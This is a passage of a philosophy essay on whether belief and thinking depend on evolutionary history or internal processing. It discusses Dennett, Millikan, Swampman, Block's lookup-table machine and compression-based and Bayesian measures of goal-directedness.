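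One could escape this conclusion by denying that the robot's meaning is merely borrowed. Dretske, who thought that learning gives a state its meaning, did roughly this. He told Dennett in a letter that an artifact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it at the moment of its creation. This view keeps original intentionality but no longer restricts it to living things. Searle can also resist the conclusion. He would deny the robot a mind because it runs on a program, not merely because somebody designed it, and nothing in Dawkins's account implies that people run on programs. Dennett's argument therefore works best against those who base the distinction on whether something was manufactured, as Fodor's retort about the vending machine seemed to do.

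They can dispute the premise that natural selection made us in the same sense that engineers made the robot. Most objections to Dennett's argument concern this premise.

### Is natural selection a designer?

Unlike the engineers, who built the robot to keep the sleeper safe, natural selection has no intentions. Searle thinks this is Darwin's main lesson, since Darwin explained how living things could look designed for a purpose when nobody had designed them. Fodor made the same point more mischievously in a 2008 interview quoted by HuffPost, saying that the trouble with Darwin was that he believed in Intelligent Design and had never quite grasped that "there really isn't a designer".

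Dennett accepts that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He also admits that it is embarrassing to derive our intentionality from that of genes, which is plainly as-if. He therefore traces it to the process of selection instead, which he says "appreciated" reasons without representing them. For example, hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a pleasant rhythm.

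This doesn't remove the difficulty. A French sentence can borrow its meaning from French speakers because their thoughts already have meaning. If the purposes of natural selection are only as-if purposes, we can't have borrowed our meaning from them in the same way. Dennett would do better to drop the talk of borrowing and argue that meaning can develop gradually where there was none before. He takes this line in *Granny versus mother nature*, a reply to Fodor, where he says the chief beauty of Darwin's vision is that it explains how meaning can come "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless". On that view, meaning doesn't need an original source, and the contrast between original and derived meaning matters much less.

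Fodor's objection in *Against Darwinism* is more technical. Biologists distinguish what a trait was selected for from its side effects, and Fodor argues that this distinction is like those we draw when we describe thoughts. A person can want the heart to pump without wanting it to thump, even if every heart that does one does the other. Selection has no mind with which to draw that distinction, so Fodor thinks explanations that rely on "selection for" are seriously flawed. For hearts there is a fairly good answer, since an animal whose heart pumped silently would have survived and one whose heart thumped without pumping would have died. But suppose that a frog's ancestors lived where nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things would have fed them equally well, so this sort of answer doesn't settle which of the two the frog's eye is for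 detecting. Dennett is content to say that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, asks whether selection can explain our traits at all. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful new trait and one that lacks it and dies. The survivor passes the trait to a daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain why she has it, and she would have it whether or not her uncle had died. Dretske took Sober's side, which may help explain why he looked to an animal's own learning for the reasons behind its behaviour. Other philosophers disagree, because cumulative selection over many generations affects which mutations become possible later. Nanay also notes that Dennett needs to explain only why minds are common in the human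 population, not why any particular person has one.

Nanay argues that even if selection helps to explain our minds, that wouldn't make their meaning derived. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his carefulness. A corkscrew has a derived function because being designed to open bottles is enough by itself to give it that function. The corresponding claim about the heart would be that mine is for pumping blood because my ancestors' hearts were selected for it. This works only if my heart and theirs are things of the same type, and Nanay doubts that anyone can say what makes them so. It can't be a shared function, since function is what we are trying to explain. It can't be shape either, because a fish's heart has fewer chambers than ours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent would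 put an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. If we count only recent ancestors, Nanay thinks we can't say how recent without asking what the trait was selected for, which brings function back in.

The point about the shirt seems right and is a serious one for Dennett. The argument about types is less convincing. We can start from one particular heart, trace the line of copying back through its owner's ancestors, and ask what the earlier organs did that kept the line going. We don't have to decide first which of those organs count as hearts. For the eagle, the answer would be flying for the recent part of the line and walking for the distant part, and there is no obvious harm in that.

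Bennett has a simpler objection to Dennett's claim that we can identify beliefs only by relying on assumptions about what evolution designed a creature to do. People had been explaining one another by their beliefs and desires for thousands of years before anyone thought of natural selection. The objection applies because Dennett's claim is about how we identify beliefs, which people evidently managed to do without Darwin. If he were saying only what beliefs turn out to be, he could fairly reply that people also talked about water for thousands of years before they knew any chemistry, and that it was H<sub>2</sub>O all along.

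Dennett brought in evolution mainly because he thought we need it to say when an animal is wrong. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes gets a piece of bark that has blown past. If we say that it believes it is getting something small and dark, it is never mistaken. Dennett would justify saying that it mistakes the bark for a fly by pointing out that its ancestors survived by eating flies. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it has several other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have good evidence that it wants flies, and so that it was mistaken about the bark. We can't get such evidence for the two-bitser, because all it does is accept coins, but Bennett sees no reason to worry if a device that simple can't make errors. He adds that the example doesn't match the theory, because the device's states change their meaning when its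 present owner wants something new, whereas an animal's evolutionary history can't change during its life.

### History as the line

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, relied even more on evolutionary history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's "proper function" roughly as what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. A thing's proper function need not be what it usually does. Very few sperm reach an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because there would be no sperm now if none had ever done it.

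Millikan explains meaning in the same way. A signal from a frog's eye makes its tongue shoot out. This helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat in front of them, so the signal means roughly that there is food in front of the frog. If somebody tosses a lead pellet and the frog swallows it, the signal was false. Beliefs and desires are more complicated, but Millikan thinks they too depend on mechanisms with the right kind of history.

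This gives us a principled line that doesn't rely on a designer. A frog's visual signal has a proper function that it can fail to perform, while water has none. Unlike Searle's line, this one puts the bacteria with magnets in them on the same side as people, because their magnets were selected for guiding them away from oxygen. Artifacts have functions too, which they get from their makers' intentions, and those depend on the makers' evolved minds. Dennett counts Millikan as an ally against original intentionality for this reason. Her theory separates things that can represent the world from things that can't, but we would still need to say which of the first group have beliefs.

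History doesn't always settle exactly what a state means, either. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because almost the only thing in nature with this symmetry is another animal facing you. The signal might mean "symmetrical pattern", "something is looking at you", or "predator, rival or mate". Millikan has a reason to reject the first, since the pattern was useful to an animal only as a sign of something else. It is less clear how she could choose between the other two, because the signal would have been useful for the same reasons under either description. Dennett thinks there is no principled way to choose.

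Searle would not accept any of these functions as facts about nature. It is a fact that the heart causes blood to circulate, but in his view, calling this its function adds no further fact and only expresses our interest in survival. Millikan can partly answer him, because it is a fact that hearts have persisted because they pump blood and not because they make noise. But Searle can accept that fact and still ask why an organ that does something different is malfunctioning. If a population of frogs started eating pellets and somehow thrived, we might say that they had changed their diet rather than that they kept making mistakes.

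### Swampman and the cow-shark

If a creature needs the right history to have thoughts, then a perfect copy without that history has none. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, goes to his house and starts writing philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

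Davidson thought that he and Swampman would differ. In his view, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson could not see how Swampman had any thoughts at all. His reasons concerned what a speaker picks up from the world and from other people. Millikan reaches the same verdict because nothing in Swampman has evolved. On her theory, his heart has no function, although it pumps, and his brain states mean nothing.

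Part of this is easy to accept. Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there, and it is at least unclear whether he could have a thought about an old friend he has never met. As we saw with the boiler on a distant duplicate of Earth, what a belief is about can depend on things outside the believer's head. But suppose Swampman sees a bottle of milk in the fridge, shuts the door, tells a visitor there is milk in there, and goes back to get it if the visitor asks for some. He has seen this bottle himself, and we can't explain what he does without supposing that he takes it to be there. He satisfies Bennett's unity condition as well as anyone, and Bennett sees nothing confused in the idea of an animal that learns but never evolved. So a history may be necessary for some beliefs but not for having any beliefs at all.

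Dretske's remark about artifacts would allow Swampman to acquire beliefs as he learned from experience, though he would have none when he stepped out of the swamp. This view is less extreme, but it still implies that he can fetch the milk on his first afternoon without believing it is there, and that he later does the same thing because he believes it is.

In a 1988 essay, Dennett said that a coin detector that reached Panama by sheer coincidence would mean nothing by its first acceptance of a balboa. If so, Swampman's first thought would mean nothing either. But later in the essay, Dennett recommends working out a thing's function from what it can do rather than from its history, because even its maker's intentions don't settle the matter. Someone who sets out to make a watch may produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. This second rule implies that Swampman has thoughts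 immediately. It fits the rest of Dennett's theory much better, since the intentional stance works on Swampman as well as it worked on Davidson.

Dennett discussed Swampman directly in 1994 but declined to give a verdict. He imagined a cow giving birth to something atom for atom like a shark. If a philosopher asked a biologist whether it was really a shark, he suggested, she would at best take the question for a laboured joke. He argued that such examples reduce one factor to zero while holding the others fixed, as a good experiment does, but that they test only our intuitions. They also depend on the assumption that sharks and beliefs have essences that settle what to call them in every conceivable case, which Dennett saw no reason to accept.

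The cow-shark is a good answer to anyone who thinks a theory of belief must cover every imaginable case. It is less effective against Millikan, because biologists classify animals largely by descent, and many of them might agree that the calf is not a shark. Millikan could say that Swampman lacks beliefs in the same sense. But a biologist who denied that the calf was a shark would still expect it to bite like one. Likewise, Swampman's friends would keep asking him where the milk is, and learning how he came into existence would give them no reason to stop.

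## The lookup table and the remote-controlled body: does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

Swampman has an ordinary brain and lacks only a past, but other philosophers have imagined systems that behave just as people do and produce their behaviour in a very different way. If such a system has no beliefs, then passing every test of behaviour isn't enough for belief. That would be a problem for Dennett, because the intentional stance works as well on the system as on us.

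The best-known example began as an objection to the Turing Test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block attacked a more careful version of this idea, which says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant being able to think or reason at all, rather than being clever.

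If the test lasts an hour, a judge can type only a finite number of things, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle prepare for all of them. They write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour is up. In an example from Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the judge remarks on the sunshine, and the machine finds the remark in its table and prints that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to lying about the weather, the table has an entry for that too. Block suggested that the programmers write down whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott adds that they must also store how long she would take to reply, since she would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

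While the test is running, the machine only compares what the judge has typed with its stored entries. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour, so a thinker need not work as we do. If we had traded films and journal articles with Martians for years, and psychologists then discovered that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, Block would still call the Martians intelligent.

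He supports this with a chess story that a colleague told him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess.

A lookup table could also control a whole body, not just a conversation. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007) imagine a table of every combination of light, pressure and so on that could reach the surface of a man's body over 150 years, with his response to each. A robot with this table on a chip would behave as he would in every situation. They call the robot Blockhead and think it has no mental life at all.

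The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A human body walks about and talks normally, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The Martians have given the computer a vast but finite number of conditionals, which specify what a typical human being with a given past would do in response to a given present stimulation. Peacocke thought the body clearly has no beliefs or desires.

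### A table too big to exist

Dennett replies that Block's machine is physically impossible, and that his own definition of an intentional system covers only systems that could exist. He is right that the machine would be too large. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, possible messages of 100 characters, which is roughly twenty words. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10<sup>63</sup> messages to cover a single remark of that length.

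Most of these messages are gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. McDermott allows messages of up to 500 characters but makes the judge stick mainly to the 10,000 most common words. He still counts about 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages at each turn. The observable universe would hold only about 10<sup>185</sup> cubes one Planck length across, which is far smaller than any atom.

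In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how fast a signal can cross it. In a blog post about this work, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he says the answer is no more than a few seconds.

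Block suggested several ways to make the table smaller. The judge could use a simplified English of 850 words, Aunt Bertha could get bored and stop listening, and the programmers could add tricks from early chatbots, which picked out key words and turned the user's sentences into questions. McDermott considers a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate set of entries for every name the judge might have given. A program that can store the name and insert it where necessary needs only one set, but it is no longer just looking up its replies. Every saving of this kind replaces memory with processing. A machine small enough to build might therefore no longer be an obvious case of something that can't think.

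But Block doesn't need the machine to be buildable. In a comment on an online forum, Block (2010) agreed that the machine is impossible but said this didn't matter because "the point is a conceptual one". Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the machine with Putnam's imaginary planet, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. The planet doesn't have to exist to show that being like water in these ways is different from being water. They argue that we can likewise understand the description of Blockhead well enough to see that acting intelligently is different from being intelligent.

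This is a fair answer to anyone defining intelligence, but McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing by denying that he was offering a definition. Turing needed to claim only that machines that pass the test do in fact think, and an impossible machine is no exception to that. Dennett can't use this defence so easily, because he holds that to have beliefs is simply to be an intentional system. Even an imaginary intentional system without beliefs would be a counterexample to that definition. Restricting the definition to possible systems looks like a way of excluding the counterexample without answering it.

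Dennett answers by comparing beliefs to magnets. Physicists would be alarmed to find something that attracted iron without the usual alignment of atoms, but they have little interest in the bare logical possibility of such a thing. When Dennett says that believers must have some internal structure, he means that this is one of the "serious necessities", which hold because of how our world works.

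This is a sensible attitude for a scientist, but it makes Dennett's theory more modest. A physicist who ignores imaginary magnets doesn't usually claim that attracting iron is all there is to being a magnet, whereas Dennett does say something like that about belief. If he means only that whatever behaves like a believer in our world will turn out to have suitable internal workings, Block could agree, since the lookup table isn't a counterexample to that claim. They would still disagree about whether those workings are part of what makes something a believer or only reliably accompany belief.

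### Oscar Wilde lies awake

Dennett also argues that Block would be wrong about the table even if it could exist, because it is often intelligent to do one's thinking in advance. A navigator goes to sea with a book of tables in which somebody has already done the hard trigonometry, and looking up a position in it is a sign of foresight. Dennett then imagines learning that Oscar Wilde lay awake most nights inventing questions that people might ask him, then polishing and memorising several dozen replies. We might admire Wilde less, but the jokes would still be funny and still be his. So if we found that a contestant in a Turing Test was using a giant table, we should conclude that an intelligent agent had been at work earlier.

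McDermott makes a similar point in small steps. At first, a single actor plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live. Next, many actors each prepare a reply to a different message the judge might send, and the judge receives the reply that fits. The actors then work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour-long conversation before it begins. The judge was plainly talking to an actor at first, and McDermott doesn't think any delay between recording a reply and sending it would mean the judge was no longer talking to actors.

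Both arguments show that somebody did some thinking, but Block had already said that the intelligence belonged to the programmers and denied that the machine had any. Wilde is a misleading comparison because he wrote his replies himself and understood the questions people asked him. The machine is more like a guest who has memorised Wilde's replies in a language he doesn't speak, along with the sounds that should prompt each one. The guest would make people laugh, but nobody who knew his method would think he was witty or that he believed what he was saying.

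Block points out that the table might also have come together by a cosmic accident. No programmers would then have done any thinking, and the machine would be exactly as unintelligent as before. He thinks it is disqualified because its processing is so simple. Dennett admits that a table with no thinking behind it is logically possible, but insists that in our world witty remarks come about only by intelligent design. So this reply, too, depends on setting aside merely logical possibilities.

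### Who is moving the body?

Dennett replies to Peacocke that the body's mind is somewhere else, or that the body is a puppet and the beliefs belong to the puppeteer. Distance alone makes no difference. If surgeons moved a woman's brain to a tank in another city and connected it to her body by radio, she would still go to the fridge because she believed there was milk in it.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a case much like Peacocke's. They suppose that Searle's Chinese Room is in Dallas, where a man called Tex follows the rules, and that it controls a robot in Hong Kong by radio. The rules are detailed enough to serve as a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. They call the whole system of robot, radio, rule book and parts of Tex's brain Lin. As the robot enters Kowloon, Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon, although Tex may never have heard of the place. Tex's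 work keeps Lin's mind going, but he doesn't share her beliefs.

It would be different if a Martian were watching through the body's eyes and pretending to be human. When the body asked for milk, the Martian might want only to fool the neighbours. To predict what the body would do, we would have to know what the Martian intended, because the body would stop acting as if it wanted milk as soon as he got tired of pretending. In the simpler case of an ordinary two-way radio, nobody credits the radio with the sensible answers it gives when a sensible person is at the other end.

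A body, then, has beliefs of its own only if it is autonomous, meaning that no other agent controls it in pursuit of other plans. This seems right, and Dennett can accept it without abandoning his theory, since the intentional stance works better when we apply it to the Martian than to the body. But autonomy doesn't give us a sharp line, because the Martian might choose only where the body goes and leave it to find its own way, or he might intervene only once a year.

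Autonomy also fails to settle the case Peacocke actually described. His Martian computer has no plans of its own, so it isn't a puppeteer. It isn't obviously the body's mind either, because all it has is an enormous list of what a typical human would do. It is Block's table controlling a body by radio, and Dennett's only remaining reply is that no such computer could exist.

### What the process must be like

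If the thinking behind the table happened earlier and the thinking behind the body happens elsewhere, Dennett seems to agree with his critics that thinking has to happen somewhere. He had already accepted a condition on the process by 1978, when he replied to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding a combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth in possibilities that makes the table so large. Block answered that this concedes the point to psychologism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system.

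Block was right about that, but it is a very mild condition. It doesn't require sentences in the head or anything resembling a brain. We can also tell from a system's behaviour whether it meets the condition. Shieber argues that the Turing Test can itself reveal whether a machine meets the extra conditions philosophers want to add to it. For example, if a machine can keep up a conversation for an hour, we know it isn't relying on a table.

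Block also thought the condition was unclear. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail it, since our brains may only delay the explosion long enough to get by. If delaying it is enough, some reduced version of his table may pass. He then described a computer that works out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could keep replying for years by solving the same equations, without any explosion, but he thought it would not be thinking.

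That example is much less clear than the table. It resembles another of Block's thought experiments, in which the people of China each act as one neuron, telephoning one another according to instructions, and together control an android by radio. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson are willing to say this system has a mind. They suggest that it looks mindless to us only because we are too close to the details, and that a microbe-sized philosopher inside a human brain might see no intelligence there either. The telephone network has the same organisation as a brain, and one could argue that the particle calculation preserves that organisation too, whereas the table does not.

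They also say that the table's contents don't depend on its past in the way a person's thoughts do. What somebody thinks on Tuesday depends on what she thought on Monday and what has happened to her since. Blockhead's past determines which entry it consults next, but not what that entry contains, because all the entries were there from the beginning. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. This is a better requirement than avoiding a combinatorial explosion, because it explains why the table isn't thinking, while the other explains only why nobody could build it. We apply the same requirement to people. If a scientist's probe put the proof of a famous conjecture into a woman's head, we wouldn't take her announcing it as a sign of her intelligence.

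McDermott doubts that this separates the table from other programs. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, so we can draw everything it might do as a branching tree, much like Block's. Suppose psychologists write a program that really thinks as Aunt Bertha would. Programmers could in principle convert it into a table by automatic rules, like those they use to make software run faster. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program.

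*GAZP vs. GLUT* gives an example of a much smaller table that suggests otherwise. A program can find the product of two numbers between 1 and 100 by calculating it each time or by looking it up among 10,000 stored answers. Both versions give the same results, but the second doesn't multiply anything. Likewise, converting Aunt Bertha's program to a table would preserve what she says, but not necessarily her thinking. McDermott's argument assumes that the thinking survives, which Block denies.

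There are many stages between calculating everything and looking everything up. A programmer could store a tenth of the products and calculate the others, then store a fifth, and so on. Most people likewise know seven times eight by heart but have to work out seventeen times eighteen. Nobody can say what proportion of its replies a system may take from memory and still count as thinking. If two people recognised faces by entirely different methods but had exactly the same abilities under all experimental conditions, Dennett would call the difference physiological rather than psychological, though he thinks it doesn't much matter where we draw that line.

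Block didn't claim to have found a sharp line either. He wrote that thinking requires a certain richness of processing and wished he could say more about what that richness is. A pure table clearly lacks it, but no table big enough to imitate a person can exist. The requirement therefore excludes none of the complicated machines that people argue about, including the language models that some critics dismiss as lookup tables. It excludes only very simple real machines, such as McCarthy's thermostat, which amounts to a table with three entries, one for each of its supposed beliefs. Nothing that happens to the thermostat changes those entries.

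## Patterns in the Game of Life and a mouse in a maze: can the boundary be measured?

Dennett never said how many successful predictions make a believer, and Block could not say how rich a system's processing must be before it counts as thinking. If belief and thinking come in degrees, it should be possible to measure them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took a first step by borrowing a test from the mathematics of data compression. Computer scientists have since devised formulas that score systems such as a mouse or a thermostat.

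### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's example is a printed strip of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, so the strip shows five black squares. It then switches the colour of a certain proportion of the dots, chosen at random. With 1% of this noise the squares are almost perfect, and with 50% they have vanished.

Copying the strip by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. Sending the rule about the squares and then correcting the errors may take fewer. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. He proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

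The obvious way to correct the errors is to list their positions. Each position takes about 10 bits, so the nine errors at 1% noise cost about 90 bits. But the 90 errors at 10% noise would cost 900 bits and save nothing, although anybody can still see the squares. Better codes exist, and Dennett's definition requires only that they exist. If a proportion p of the dots is wrong, the best code for the errors takes on average

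900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits.

| Noise | Bits for the errors | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule about the squares also takes a few bits, so at 50% noise the supposedly shorter description is slightly longer than the list. The saving shrinks smoothly as the noise increases, but it does reach zero, which fits Bennett's earlier point that a scale of degrees can have a bottom.

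Only pure noise has no description shorter than the full record. The lectern's behaviour is easy to shorten, because "it stays where it is" covers a very long record in a few words. So a pattern in something's behaviour isn't enough to make it a believer. Attributing beliefs and desires to it has to be what shortens the description.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's main example of this is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. McCarthy had already used it as a simplified model of the world in *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975). The game has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick of the clock. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and in every other case it will be off. That rule is the whole physics of the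 Life world, so anyone who applies it can predict the state of every cell perfectly.

In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears one step further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider that runs into it and then repair itself. People who watch the game soon talk about gliders moving, although no cell ever moves. This lets them predict what will happen faster than by applying the rule to each cell, with a small risk of error because stray debris can wreck an eater. In Dennett's terms, they have switched from the physical stance to the design stance.

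Mathematicians have proved that such parts can form a universal computer, which can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-copying version would take about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide, and from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would look like a hazy glow. Dennett imagines that this machine is running a chess program that plays against itself. An observer who knew only the rule for cells would have to work through trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised the glow was a chess player could work out White's best move in her head, and then predict which stream of gliders would come next.

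She needs to know which gliders stand for "rook takes queen", and this seems to leave room for cheating, since a sufficiently complicated key would let somebody read a game of chess into confetti. Dennett discusses a similar trick with the dots. Someone could name one strip "F" and send only the letter, but a system with a name for every possible strip would need names 900 bits long. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can do the interpreting. The Life computer should pass because one key works for every game it plays, whereas the confetti fails because its key would have to contain the game.

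The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only the things described by a world's physics can be real in it. It is less useful against Searle, because the black squares on the strip are a real pattern too, and they don't believe anything. Searle could agree that talk of chess captures something real about the glowing cells and still say that they only behave as if they wanted to win.

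### Mild realism

Dennett called his position "mild realism" and placed it between several others. Fodor thought that the pattern we see in people's behaviour must come from a tidier pattern in their brains, partly hidden by noise. Dennett used his dots to show that it need not. You can print perfect squares and then add errors, but you can also scatter black dots more thickly around five places, then repeatedly pick a small window and change all the dots in it to the majority colour. The edges of the squares gradually sharpen, although no step in the process refers to squares.

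Paul Churchland, at the other extreme, expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett allows that this might happen. But a description of somebody's neurons could be so long that it would hardly improve on the full list, and few people would want to use it. Dennett also disagrees with Richard Rorty, who, on Dennett's reading, thought the pattern existed only in the minds of observers. Astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but Dennett says that nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns, though some people have by selling them.

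Mild realism raises the question of whether a pattern can cause anything. We say a woman went to the fridge because she believed there was milk in it, which seems to require a cause inside her. Dennett answers with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo. The difference depends on what people come to believe when they see the sign, and changing the colour of the letters would matter much less. He thinks anyone who finds such a pattern has found a cause. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) defends him on a related point, arguing that we have too little reason to think our everyday talk of beliefs commits us to inner states that cause actions.

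John Haugeland complained that Dennett seemed to define a pattern in two ways, as something an observer can recognise and as something independent of any observer. Dennett replied in 1993 that any series that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if the only such observer is the whole universe. That makes patterns objective, but an observer the size of the universe has little to do with anybody's point of view. In the same reply, Dennett admitted that calling his view "mild realism" had been at least a tactical mistake.

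### Two readings of Ella

Dennett imagines two people who find different patterns in the same strip of dots. Jones sees plain squares with 33% noise. Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and has to allow for only 5% errors. By the formula above, Jones needs about 823 bits for his errors and Brown needs about 258. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall if his rule takes fewer than about 565 extra bits to state. If both descriptions are shorter than the full list, both patterns are real. Jones may still prefer his own pattern because it is easier to use and lets him place more bets.

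Dennett then supposes that Brown and Jones are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Dennett thinks that even if she does, Brown's interpretation need not have been better. Jones can treat this as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If both men are right equally often in the long run, and neither can find any regularity in his own errors, Dennett sees no deeper fact that would show which man had described her real beliefs.

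Dennett concedes that a close look at the last moments before Ella acted would have favoured Brown, but he says that anyone who looked that closely would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This reply is weak. If Ella made a decision, what happened in her brain as she made it is evidence about what she decided, and Dennett himself held that a believer must have suitable internal structure.

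McCarthy thought that such ties would almost never happen. In his 1988 notes on Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he compared interpreting a mind to breaking a code. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, but usually only one key turns thirty or so letters of the message into readable English. A person's beliefs form a far more complex structure than a cipher. McCarthy reckoned that a second interpretation that predicted equally well was less likely than Putnam, who had raised the doubt, dying because all the oxygen molecules had rushed away from his lungs.

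He was right that a long record makes a great difference. Brown's extra 565 bits are a large part of a description of 900 dots, but they would hardly matter in a description of a million. So if one interpretation leads to fewer errors, it will give the shorter description once the record is long enough. That doesn't settle Ella's case, because the two interpretations of her are wrong equally often. A code-breaker also has an advantage that Brown and Jones lack, since the right key leaves no errors. McCarthy's argument shows that we are very unlikely to find a completely different set of beliefs that fits Ella equally well, but Dennett needs only two interpretations that agree about most things and differ about a few.

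McCarthy also thought prediction alone was the wrong goal. Somebody could predict the paths of the planets perfectly without knowing that energy is conserved. He applied the same standard to the frog that snaps at lead pellets. He pointed out in his notes that saying the frog only wants small dark objects explains less about it than saying it is hungry. When two interpretations predict a creature's behaviour equally well, we might therefore prefer the one that explains more. This would reduce the number of ties but probably wouldn't remove them all.

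### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and they use the calculation to judge whether it is an agent or a device. A device follows a table that sets its direction based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are more than 10<sup>14</sup> such tables. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it.

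Each possible device gives some probability to the path that the triangle actually took, and so does each possible agent. Call the average for all the devices M<sub>d</sub> and the average for all the agents M<sub>g</sub>. If the odds are even to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the path) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

This is closely related to Dennett's test. The more probable a description makes a path, the fewer bits we need to record the path using that description. The calculation therefore tests whether talk of goals gives a shorter description than talk of mechanisms, which is roughly what Bennett's unity condition requires.

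When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. In another test it wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, and the odds in favour of an agent rose to nearly 100,000 to one. The longer path provided more evidence, though the clumsy route plainly didn't make the triangle a better agent. So the odds measure how confident we should be that something is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

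The result also depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In one test the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. For that path, the calculation overwhelmingly favours an agent if agents may change their goals, but overwhelmingly favours a device if each agent must keep a single goal. When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device, but only because the possible agents fitted its path even worse than the possible devices did.

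*Agents and Devices* explains that trying to avoid this by considering every device a computer could simulate creates a new problem. We can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by attaching one fixed program that works out what a rational agent would do. The device description is then never longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program, however much the agent does. To keep a real difference between the two, we have to penalize descriptions for computing time as well as length. This is Nozick's problem about the Martians in mathematical form. The Martians have unlimited computing power, so they gain little by treating us as agents, whereas an observer with limited time gains a great deal.

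### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on goals with random guessing instead of with a mechanism. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and illustrate it with a mouse. The mouse starts in the middle, sees cheese to its left or right, and goes one way or the other. MEG measures how well we can predict its choices by supposing that it wants the cheese.

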